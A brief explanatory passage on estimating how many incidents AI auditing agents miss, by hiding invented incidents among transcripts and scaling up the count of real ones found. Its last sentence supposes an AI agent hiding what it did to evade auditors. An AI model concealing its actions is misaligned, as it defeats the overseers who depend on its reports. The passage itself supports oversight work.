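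Auditors can estimate how much their AI agents miss by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the agents report. If the agents found 40 out of 50, they would be missing about a fifth, so an auditor whose agents had reported eight real incidents should expect there to be about ten. The true number could be higher, because an AI agent that hides what it did may be much harder to catch than anything the auditor invented.
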